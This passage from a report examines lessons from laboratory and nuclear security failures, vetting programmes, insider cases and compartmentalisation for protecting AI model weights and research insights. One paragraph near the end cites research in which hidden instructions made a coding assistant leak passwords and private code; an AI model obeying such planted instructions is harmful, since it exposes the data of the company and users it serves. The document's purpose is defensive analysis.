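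Defra, the environment department, licensed and inspected the institute but also paid for about 65 per cent of its work. It assigned less than half of one veterinary official's time to all the laboratories in the top category. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations for the government, concluded that an independent regulator would have acted on the letters about the drains. Defra officials told the Select Committee that regulation could improve but had not caused the release, because site managers were responsible for biosecurity. Managers could have repaired the pipes without an order, but Defra had good reason to insist on repairs, because it had taken part in the correspondence and its inspectors knew that the waste might contain live virus.

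At Y-12, one contractor managed the security equipment and another supplied the guards who depended on it. Federal managers rated the site highly, based on reports that drew on the contractors' own assessments. One federal official told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had instructions not to evaluate how the contractors did their work. Dugway had a related problem. The Army and Navy laboratories that handled biological agents answered to four separate chains of command and used different procedures.

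Cost pressure affected security at Y-12. Its managers had orders to plan for lower security spending, and the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside buildings and planned to cut 70 posts. Builders had also left out an extra barrier around the uranium building. Some officials told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that the barrier was omitted to save money, while another thought the building was strong enough without it.

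However, Y-12 was also spending $85 million on new security technology. It added no maintenance staff to install it, so workers put off repairs to do the installation and the backlog grew. At Pirbright, the government had agreed in 2005 to a £121 million redevelopment due to finish in about 2012, and changes to those plans helped delay the new pipes. At both sites, planned improvements drew effort away from equipment already in use. An AI company waiting for better chips or a new shielded building could neglect its current equipment in the same way.

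Extra money did not quickly solve Y-12's security problems. The site had spent more than $50 million on improvements without developing a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems, according to an Inspector General's audit quoted in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

### A release that officials denied

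Investigators at Pirbright and Y-12 could question staff and examine equipment. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and local doctors later said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. An American and Russian team that visited in 1992 and 1993 had to work out what had happened from evidence about the victims.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) used interviews, gravestones and surviving medical notes to map where 66 patients had probably spent their days in early April. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve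 classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that 2 April was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the line.

This is strong evidence of where and when the spores escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. They could not determine what the facility had been doing or which barrier had failed. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and not replaced it. The 1994 study contains no evidence on that point, so Sverdlovsk is weak evidence for claims about maintenance.

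### Why another barrier adds less than it seems

Designers often respond to a failure by adding a barrier. Suppose a site has three barriers and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such a failure happens 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or one time in a hundred. Each barrier also fails on its own about 9 per cent of the time, so the chance of all three doing so at once is about 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107, or one in 93. The site is nearly 11 times as likely to lose all its barriers as it would be if they always failed independently.

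| Number of barriers | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

A fourth barrier hardly helps, because the risk can't fall below the one-in-a-hundred chance of the shared cause, however many barriers there are. Halving the share of common-cause failures would help much more, lowering the risk with three barriers from one in 93 to about one in 170.

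The share of one tenth is only an illustration, and the real share could be much higher at a badly run site. Bhopal's refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare tower were separate machines, but the same managers had let all of them go out of use. The paired encryption devices that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires would not help if one administrator held the passwords to both and an intruder stole them. Shared causes may be especially common in software, because engineers often copy one configuration to thousands of machines.

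### Can more guards make a site less safe?

People can also be a common cause of failure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. A new guard might help the attackers. Guards might also pay less attention if they expect colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel better protected might take greater risks.

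The first danger grows with the size of the force. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile, the chance that all of 100 guards are loyal is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. That leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one hostile guard, which rises to about 39 per cent with 500 guards.

This calculation leaves out the protection that guards provide and whether a hostile guard could do serious harm alone. It also assumes that each guard's chance of being hostile is independent of the others', although one recruiter could bring in several hostile guards. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, the Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn accepted that a larger force could have harmful effects, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But he pointed out that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully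 about numbers, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

Whether a larger guard force makes a site safer depends partly on how much risk the new guards bring, as an example with invented figures shows. A site faces a 1 per cent chance each year of an armed attack. Increasing the force from 100 guards to 500 cuts the attackers' chance of success from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, which lowers the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points. If one guard in 1,000 is hostile, the 400 new guards will include 0.4 hostile ones on average. If each hostile guard has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing an equally bad loss, the new guards add 0.4 percentage points of risk, which cancels the reduction. The larger force would be worthwhile with better vetting or a rule that nobody acts alone, but harmful with careless hiring.

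*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a generic security system. In the simulation, common-cause errors could make adding guards counterproductive, and inattention among guards made this worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. These results show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but a simulation cannot measure how often real guard forces behave this way.

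Sagan's argument applies more strongly to people who can read model weights than to guards, because extra guards at least help to repel attackers, while extra engineers with access to the weights usually add no protection. At the same one-in-a-thousand rate, a group of 30 engineers has about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one hostile person, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. This supports the experts in RAND's 2024 study who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, although it does not measure how much useful work a company would lose by doing so.

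### What inquiries leave uncounted

Inquiries start after something has gone wrong, so they cannot show how often the same faults do no harm. Y-12 had a repair backlog when intruders got in, but other sites may have had similar backlogs and no intruders. To measure the danger of a backlog, researchers would have to compare sites with and without one, including sites that had no intrusion.

Y-12's own history shows the difficulty. Earlier inspections, which the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General listed alongside its 2012 findings, had uncovered these problems:

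- Sixteen foreign construction workers had entered the site with false documents.
- Guards on the surrounding Oak Ridge Reservation had spent about 40 per cent less time on combat refresher training than planned, and had signed for training they did not receive.
- As many as 37 laptops might have entered a restricted area improperly.

The Inspector General reported no theft of uranium resulting from these lapses. The lapses could be warnings that managers should have heeded, or evidence that a serious loss usually requires several faults at once.

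Test results are not fully reliable either. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. Guards who see a test in advance can pass it without being ready, so good results may hide weaknesses.

Few of these cases yield a failure rate. Dugway is an exception, because just over half of its retested lots contained live spores, although the 53 lots no longer in stock may have been different. The US Federal Select Agent Program publishes annual figures for the thefts, losses and releases that registered laboratories report. Dividing these figures by the number of laboratories gives a rough incident rate, but it includes only incidents that staff notice and report, and Dugway shipped live anthrax for more than a decade before anyone noticed.

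Honest reporting can also make a laboratory's record look worse than if it had kept quiet. The Pirbright Institute, as the research centre is now known, later paid a £22,000 fine for licence breaches that it had reported itself and that released no virus.

A clean record is also weak evidence when it is short. Suppose ten AI facilities each operate for three years without a theft, and would certainly have noticed one. The true risk could still be as high as 10 per cent per facility per year, since at that rate there is about a 4 per cent chance of no thefts in 30 facility-years.

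None of the five cases involved a skilled thief or a spy, unlike the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to an Army scientist. The cases are therefore better evidence about neglect and error than about espionage. They also can't show how likely a given fault is to cause a disaster. But the way some faults weaken protection is clear without statistics. A broken camera shows nothing, and a method for killing spores may fail if it hasn't been tested on them.

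### Which lessons apply to files?

The lessons about maintenance apply almost directly to AI companies. Y-12's staff checked that their devices sent a signal, and an AI company could make the same mistake by checking that its network monitor is running but not whether it would detect a theft. The limit on outgoing data, described earlier, would still slow a thief while the monitor was faulty. But if the fault lasted six months, as the camera fault at Y-12 did, a thief could take about 197 gigabytes at 100 kilobits per second. That is more than two copies of an 80-gigabyte design tool, or about a fifth of a one-terabyte general model.

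An imperfect barrier is more useful for model weights than for viruses, provided that someone stops the leak. At Pirbright, a treatment that destroyed 99.99 per cent of the virus in the waste could still have released enough to start an outbreak, because a virus multiplies. A thief who obtained only 0.01 per cent of a one-terabyte model would have 100 megabytes of numbers and no working model. The leak still has to be stopped because a thief can put stolen pieces of a file together, and they last indefinitely, unlike foot-and-mouth virus, which survives in soil for about three days in warm weather and four weeks in cold weather. With encryption keys and algorithmic insights, as with viruses, a very small leak can be enough.

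AI companies also cannot expect outsiders to discover their failures. Sick cattle revealed the escape at Pirbright, a customer found Dugway's live spores, and the pattern of deaths at Sverdlovsk contradicted the official story. The theft of a model doesn't make anyone ill, so a company must rely mostly on its own records, which are reliable only if staff follow the access rules. After the 2014 anthrax incident, CDC struggled to identify everyone who might have been exposed, partly because staff had followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards. If engineers did the same at a data centre, or shared an account, the records might not show who had been near the weights.

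## How are people chosen, and how well does vetting work?

At an AI company, the engineers who could steal the weights often work closely with the people who keep the access records, and sometimes they are the same people. The company needs a reason to trust them, so it usually relies on vetting, which means checking a person's background, conduct and ties before granting access and at intervals afterwards.

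### Government investigators or a private scheme

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to vet anyone who may enter a weight enclave unescorted. One is a formal partnership in which government investigators would examine each person and officials would decide who passes, as they do for security clearances. The task force expects this route to give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree to take part and might need new legal powers.

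In the United States, a federal agency must sponsor a company's employee for a security clearance, and the employee's job must require access to classified information, according to RAND. A company's own weights are not normally classified, so an engineer who looks after them may not qualify. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the memorandum listed personnel vetting among the possible kinds of help.

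The other route is the Sensitivity Levels Framework, which companies can run without the government. Under *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a company assigns every position a level from SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) to SenL-5 (custodians of the weights). The level depends on the position's access to covered models and critical security systems, and the company reviews the levels every year.

| Level | Background check | What the employee accepts |
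|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form, checked against sources a private employer can lawfully use | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and with referees | Also giving notice of travel, and a second person's approval for sensitive acts |
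| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

The task force modelled the disclosure form on Standard Form 86, on which applicants for US clearances list their past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Monitoring also increases with the level. The lowest level involves periodic criminal record checks and account audits, while at the highest the company closely watches what custodians do on the most restricted systems.

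Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, the lowest level, and every 13 months at SenL-5, the highest. They also repeat it when someone moves to a higher level or when monitoring finds something worrying. If an employee's circumstances change at a random moment, the next scheduled check is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months away at SenL-5. That difference is small, so the interviews and closer monitoring probably protect the weights more than the shorter interval does.

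The standard also allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls. A company in a hurry to hire could come to depend on this exception, much as Y-12 came to depend on its stopgaps for broken cameras.

### What a private employer cannot see or do

A private employer can buy criminal and credit records, confirm past jobs and call references, but it cannot search government intelligence files. Those files may hold the only evidence against a person working for a foreign intelligence service, who may have no debts or convictions and excellent references. The task force accepts that private vetting is inherently limited and lists whether it is adequate for SL5 among its main open questions.

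State law adds restrictions on vetting. Many leading AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers employers who hire an outside firm to look into a person's character and way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate it concerns.

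State privacy laws can also complicate monitoring after hiring. California's privacy law gives employees rights over the personal data their employer collects. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue over violations. A facility in Illinois could use a fingerprint reader at its door, but it would need a lawful alternative for anyone who refused. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes whether its monitoring is feasible in these two states.

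Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override specific state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Both changes would make it easier to act on secret information but harder to correct mistakes. If investigators confuse a candidate with someone of the same name, the candidate can't point out the error without seeing the report. Federal rules for nuclear plants give applicants a right to review and correct the information collected about them, although those checks depend mostly on ordinary records rather than intelligence.

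Employees outside the United States are also difficult to vet. Countries differ in what their criminal and credit records contain and in who may see them, and the task force has not decided what would count as an equivalent check. The American programme for dangerous pathogens would be hard to apply to these employees, because it requires applicants to be physically in the United States with a valid immigration status. An AI company with researchers in London or Zurich would need help from the British or Swiss government to vet them, or would have to keep them away from the weights.

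### Three programmes with legal force

Three American programmes for nuclear and biological sites have the legal backing that a private scheme lacks.

| | Human Reliability Program | Nuclear power plant access | Select agent risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People with access to nuclear explosives or to the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, and people who guard or transport either | People who enter protected areas unescorted, could harm the plant by computer, or help to defend it | Anyone able to get hold of a listed pathogen or toxin |
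| What is checked | Federal clearance, physical and mental health, drug and alcohol use, and conduct at work | Identity, work history, credit, criminal record, reputation and psychological health | Criminal, immigration, mental health and national security records |
| How often | Every 12 months | Supervisor's review every year; criminal and credit records every five years, or three for critical jobs | At least every three years, with automatic notice of arrests |
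| Who can remove a person | The supervisor, immediately; a senior federal manager can revoke certification | The plant's reviewing official | Federal regulators, or the laboratory itself |

The Energy Department's programme is the most intrusive. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, even people who hold the department's "Q" clearance need a separate certification. They see a doctor and have an interview with a psychologist every year, and take a written psychological test every third year. They must report for unannounced drug or alcohol tests within two hours. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff before returning to normal duties. Some must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie-detector test. Officials resolve any doubt about a person in favour of security.

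Under the programme, a supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must stop that person's sensitive work immediately, bar them from the material even with an escort, and notify managers within 24 hours. The removal is a temporary precaution that implies no guilt and is not in itself a reason to cut anyone's pay. This makes it easier to act on a suspicion, since a supervisor might otherwise hesitate to report a colleague over what could turn out to be a family crisis.

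Another rule limits how many people need such scrutiny. Before nominating an extra position for the programme, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and must adopt those controls if practicable. An AI company could apply the same test to its researchers, since those who use a model only through a restricted interface would not need as much vetting as a custodian.

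The rules for nuclear power plants cover computer access more fully. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* applies to anyone who could harm a plant's safety or security electronically, even from off site. Network administrators and IT security staff count as critical, so, like armed guards and reactor operators, they have their criminal and credit records checked every three years and a psychological reassessment every five. Managers must also re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, to remove anyone who has changed jobs and no longer needs to go in.

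At nuclear plants, the people who collect and judge personal information for vetting must pass vetting themselves. Plant operators also share their access decisions. If one plant has denied a person access, another may not let that person in, even under escort, until they have completed full vetting. An engineer who leaves one AI company under suspicion could apply to a competitor that knows nothing about it. Sharing such information would help employers, but the nuclear rules also give the rejected person the grounds for the decision and an impartial internal review. Without those rights, one company's mistake could shut a person out of the whole industry.

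The programme for pathogens is closer to a records check. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, nobody may handle a listed agent until the FBI has assessed them and federal officials have approved them. A private AI company has no right to search most of the databases that the FBI's analysts use for this assessment. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists these databases, which include classified FBI files, Canadian police data and military mental health records.

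Most of the grounds for exclusion are matters of fact, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Marijuana use in the past year counts, even in states that have legalised it. Officials may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of being a foreign agent. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, a person who loses access can appeal within 180 days but remains barred in the meantime.

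A records check provides little information about someone's present state of mind. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must therefore also assess people themselves before granting access and continue to assess them afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* requires laboratories to give staff ways to report their own problems and worrying behaviour by colleagues. The two nuclear programmes also require such reports. These can reveal a change long before the next records check, but only if staff trust managers to treat them fairly.

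### Five hostile people among 5,000

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, five of them hostile. Its vetting catches 80 per cent of hostile people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four of the hostile insiders and about 250 innocent people, so a flagged employee has less than a 2 per cent chance of being hostile.

This is the base-rate problem. When very few people have the trait being tested for, most of those flagged will not have it, even if the test is fairly accurate. The vetting in the example is still useful because it reduces the share of hostile people from one in 1,000 among all staff to about one in 4,750 among those who pass. But dismissing everyone flagged would remove about 62 innocent employees for each hostile one.

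In its 2003 study of the polygraph, the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail fewer innocent people, 39 would still fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985, passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994.

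Adding a second check can reduce one kind of error, but it usually increases the other. In the table below, the imaginary company adds a check that is as accurate as the first and errs independently of it.

| When the company acts | Hostile people found, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged, out of 4,995 |
|---|---|---|
| One check flags someone | 4 | About 250 |
| Either of two checks flags someone | 4.8 on average | About 487 |
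| Both checks flag someone | 3.2 on average | About 12 |

The company can get some of the benefit of both rules by matching its response to the evidence. It might ask a few questions or look more closely at the person's access records after one flag, and suspend access while it investigates after two. The temporary removals in the Human Reliability Program suit this approach because an innocent person can return to work without a finding against them.

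The figures are worse if both checks share a weakness. Someone who lies convincingly on the disclosure form may defeat both a records search based on that form and an interview about it. This is the same common-cause problem that affects barriers. Combining an interview with independent logs of the person's network activity should protect better than two checks based on the same form.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent staff, five independent rounds would wrongly flag about 23 per cent of them at least once. Staff who see many flagged colleagues cleared may stop taking flags seriously, as the guards at Y-12 may have done with fence alarms after many false ones.

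Giving fewer people access also helps, because the company can investigate each flagged person thoroughly. If only 30 people can reach the weights, the same check will wrongly flag one or two of them. With 5,000 people, it would wrongly flag about 250. At 40 hours each, investigating them would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six full-time investigators.

Real programmes can have much lower flag rates than the example. The FBI had completed 88,536 pathogen risk assessments by July 2024 and found 500 people to be restricted, or about 0.6 per cent. A 5 per cent rate would have meant more than 4,400 restricted people. During 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

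The low rate reflects the programme's use of factual grounds for exclusion and doesn't show how well the programme detects bad intentions. Someone can lack valid immigration status without being dangerous, and a scientist planning an attack may have a spotless record. Officials can't measure the detection rate because nobody knows how many dangerous people have passed.

### A scientist with years of warning signs

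In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and news organisations. The letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. After an investigation lasting most of a decade, the Justice Department identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, when prosecutors were about to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

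A federal judge authorised nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. In 2011 the panel reported that his decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from a security clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. Ivins had left his psychiatric history off medical forms, and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give, CBS News' *Panel* reports. The panel found that the disqualifying information was in his medical record and that staff could have obtained it if they had looked, according to Good Morning America.

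The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009, an Army spokesman told CBS News. He kept his access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. Yearly medical checks like those the Energy Department requires might have given the laboratory more chances to detect his condition. But those checks also depend partly on employees reporting their own treatment, and Ivins had a strong reason to hide his.

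The panel considered the attacks foreseeable and preventable. That conclusion depends on Ivins having sent the letters, which the scientific evidence does not prove. The FBI used genetic tests to link the anthrax to a flask in his care. The National Research Council, which reviewed this work a month before the panel reported, found the tests consistent with that link but not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. According to KUNC (2011), the panel argued that his psychiatric history added considerable circumstantial evidence of guilt. But it is close to circular to use that history to identify him as the attacker and then cite the attack to show that the history was a warning.

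Background investigators had clues about a man who worked with anthrax and did not pursue them. The panel's criticism of those checks holds even if someone else sent the letters. But the failure does not justify barring from laboratories everyone who has had psychiatric treatment. Very few such people are violent, so a ban would exclude many harmless scientists and encourage others to avoid treatment or hide it. The panel did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

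Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan used the Ivins case in their 2014 guide to insider threats, which draws on thefts, murders and leaks at many kinds of organisation. They warned managers against assuming that background checks will solve the problem or that colleagues will recognise warning signs. They also wrote that managers often believe serious betrayal happens only in other organisations. The guide's cases show that people who passed vetting have gone on to do great harm, but because it collects failures, it cannot show how often vetting keeps a dangerous person out.

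Vetting also cannot rule out coercion of loyal staff. In December 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank employees hostage and forced the men to help remove more than £26 million from the bank's headquarters in Belfast. Better background checks would not have prevented this, since the robbers needed only employees with access and families. A foreign intelligence service could use the same method against an engineer who can reach model weights.

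### An engineer who formed new ties

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about 11 months, starting in May 2022, he copied to a personal account more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. In June 2022 a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

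Ding's most incriminating ties did not exist when Google hired him, and no entry check could have found an offer that came three years later. The case therefore supports repeated checks, though their timing would have mattered. A check every 18 months would have had about a 61 per cent chance of falling within the 11 months of copying, and one every 13 months about an 85 per cent chance. Even then, the check would have had to uncover business dealings in another country that Ding was hiding from Google.

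The private scheme's rules on foreign contacts and second jobs, which begin at SenL-3, address this situation more directly. An honest employee would report the job offer, and the company could then reduce that person's access. Hiding the offer would break a clear rule, so the company could act as soon as it found out, without first having to prove theft.

Ding also took steps to avoid detection. According to prosecutors, he pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work. Google questioned him in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began. Better records of how data left the laptop might have revealed the theft sooner than another background interview. A cap on enclave traffic would not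 have stopped him, because he took know-how rather than model weights.

### Should foreign staff have less access?

Ding's conviction strengthened the case for limiting foreign employees' access to advanced AI. Supporters of such limits argue that a foreign state can pressure its citizens, especially through relatives at home, and that an American employer can check very little of a person's life abroad. A model worth billions of dollars gives such a state a strong motive to apply that pressure.

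Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the companies objected, according to reporting by The Information cited by Just Security. Then on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign staff. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

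American AI companies would find it very hard to do without foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A separate survey found that 38 per cent of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These figures cover the research field as a whole; companies do not publish such figures for their own staff. A blanket ban on foreign researchers could also help China, the rival it was meant to hinder, because researchers who left for China would take their algorithmic insights with them.

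Nationality is a poor screening test even on assumptions that favour it. Suppose 2,000 of the imaginary company's 5,000 staff are foreign, and four of its five hostile insiders are among them. A foreign employee is then six times as likely to be hostile as an American one. Barring all foreign staff would exclude four hostile people and 1,996 innocent ones. The earlier check also found four hostile people but wrongly flagged about 250, most of whom would face only an investigation.

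American law also limits how employers can screen people by nationality or citizenship. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, except in jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order. Immigration law protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires employers to discriminate. An employer that excludes foreigners merely as a precaution may therefore be breaking the law. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules to justify not hiring refugees and people granted asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

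Export law nevertheless requires companies to consider nationality in some cases. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chip makers and defence contractors have long dealt with this rule through technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled material and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

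Just Security proposes that AI companies adopt these plans and match screening to each employee's access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help make weapons, would answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Companies would also have to log employees' prompts and the model's answers, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any stored file.

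The proposal's advantage is that it looks at conduct, which can reveal a risk in a citizen as well as in a foreigner. Such questions would cover Ding's business in China, but they would have exposed it only if he had answered truthfully or left traces that investigators could find. They will also turn up visits to parents and calls to old friends, so reviewers will see many innocent contacts for each dangerous one. A company that disqualified people for any such contact would in effect bring back a ban on foreign staff.

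Some cases will remain difficult however good the vetting is. American rules on military technology set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain controlled military data. Just Security proposes keeping employees who are Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other research. This would affect far fewer people than a general ban, but the company would need rules that reliably keep the two kinds of work apart.

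## What rules do staff work under, and how are they trained?

Vetting misses some hostile people, and others turn hostile or come under pressure after they have passed. Working rules limit how much any one person can take and catch honest mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found several routes open even to amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking staff, getting secrets from former employees and planting bad code in software that the company uses. All of these rely mainly on lapses by the defender, so fairly ordinary rules can make a real difference.

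### Who may know what

Under a need-to-know rule, staff see only the information their work requires. Compartmentalisation formalises this by dividing a company's secrets into separate groups, so that access to one group gives no access to the others. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that insights need this kind of protection, though they disagreed about a lot else.

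The study explains compartments with an imaginary company. One team has a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. A researcher who chooses training data on another team needs to know how well the recipe works with different data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. An attacker who breaks into any one of those employees' accounts gets the recipe.

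At level 2 of the study's five-level scale, a researcher who wants another team's recipe asks a manager, and that team's leader sends a summary instead. Only custom and good judgement enforce this. At level 3, each team's work has a codeword and a list of people authorised to see it. Someone on the recipe team writes a sanitised summary, and sending it triggers an alert from monitoring software because nothing has passed between the two compartments before.

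At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and each copy carries a hidden marker that identifies its recipient. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one can't read the data in the other. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrative office, and the summary comes back on a drive that two people hand over.

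Other rules tighten at the same time:

| Level | Where and how people work | What the company asks of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Company-managed phones and laptops | Security training and a formal departure procedure |
| 3 | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research; clear desks | Background screening, random spot checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Remote work only from approved fixed places; no outside devices in secure areas; searches on exit | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, compulsory leave, job rotation and review of publications |
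| 5 | No remote work; rooms built to the intelligence standard | Government clearance or an equivalent, travel restrictions and possibly living on site |

Compartments can keep staff from hearing about a useful idea, and they can't request a summary of something they don't know exists. The example partly obscures this drawback because the researcher already knew that a recipe existed and could ask about it.

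Compartments can also fail because of the people who maintain them. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to top-secret systems because he helped run them. He read intelligence that his job did not require and posted some of it online in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had noticed his interest in the material and told him to stop pursuing it. An Air Force inquiry later found that members of his night crew sometimes worked alone and that nothing monitored what they printed.

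An AI assistant that can search all of a company's files creates a similar weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that hidden instructions could make GitHub's coding assistant leak passwords and code from private projects. Level 4 of their scale rules out assistants that send material to an outside vendor. A company's own assistant would still need to be restricted by compartment.

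### Two people at a time

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present in a sensitive place or during a sensitive task. Dual approval applies the same idea to computer commands. For example, a system might not copy the weights until two people have separately agreed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least one of the two to be a custodian, someone at the highest sensitivity level. Engineers can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone.

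In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the US National Security Agency, copied a huge number of its secret files. The agency's director then told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. An administrator who can act alone can often switch off the records that would reveal a theft.

If one custodian in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that two chosen at random are both hostile is one in a million. But if a hostile custodian has a one-in-20 chance of recruiting their partner, the chance that both end up hostile rises to about one in 10,000. The standard suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Rotation gives a hostile custodian less time to recruit each colleague, although it also gives them more colleagues to approach.

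Dual approval probably fails more often because an honest partner isn't paying attention. An engineer who receives 40 approval requests a day is likely to approve most of them without much thought, so dual approval works best for a few rare, serious acts. It can also cause dangerous delays in an emergency, but an emergency override gives an attacker a way around the rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow no exceptions at level 5, even when systems are down.

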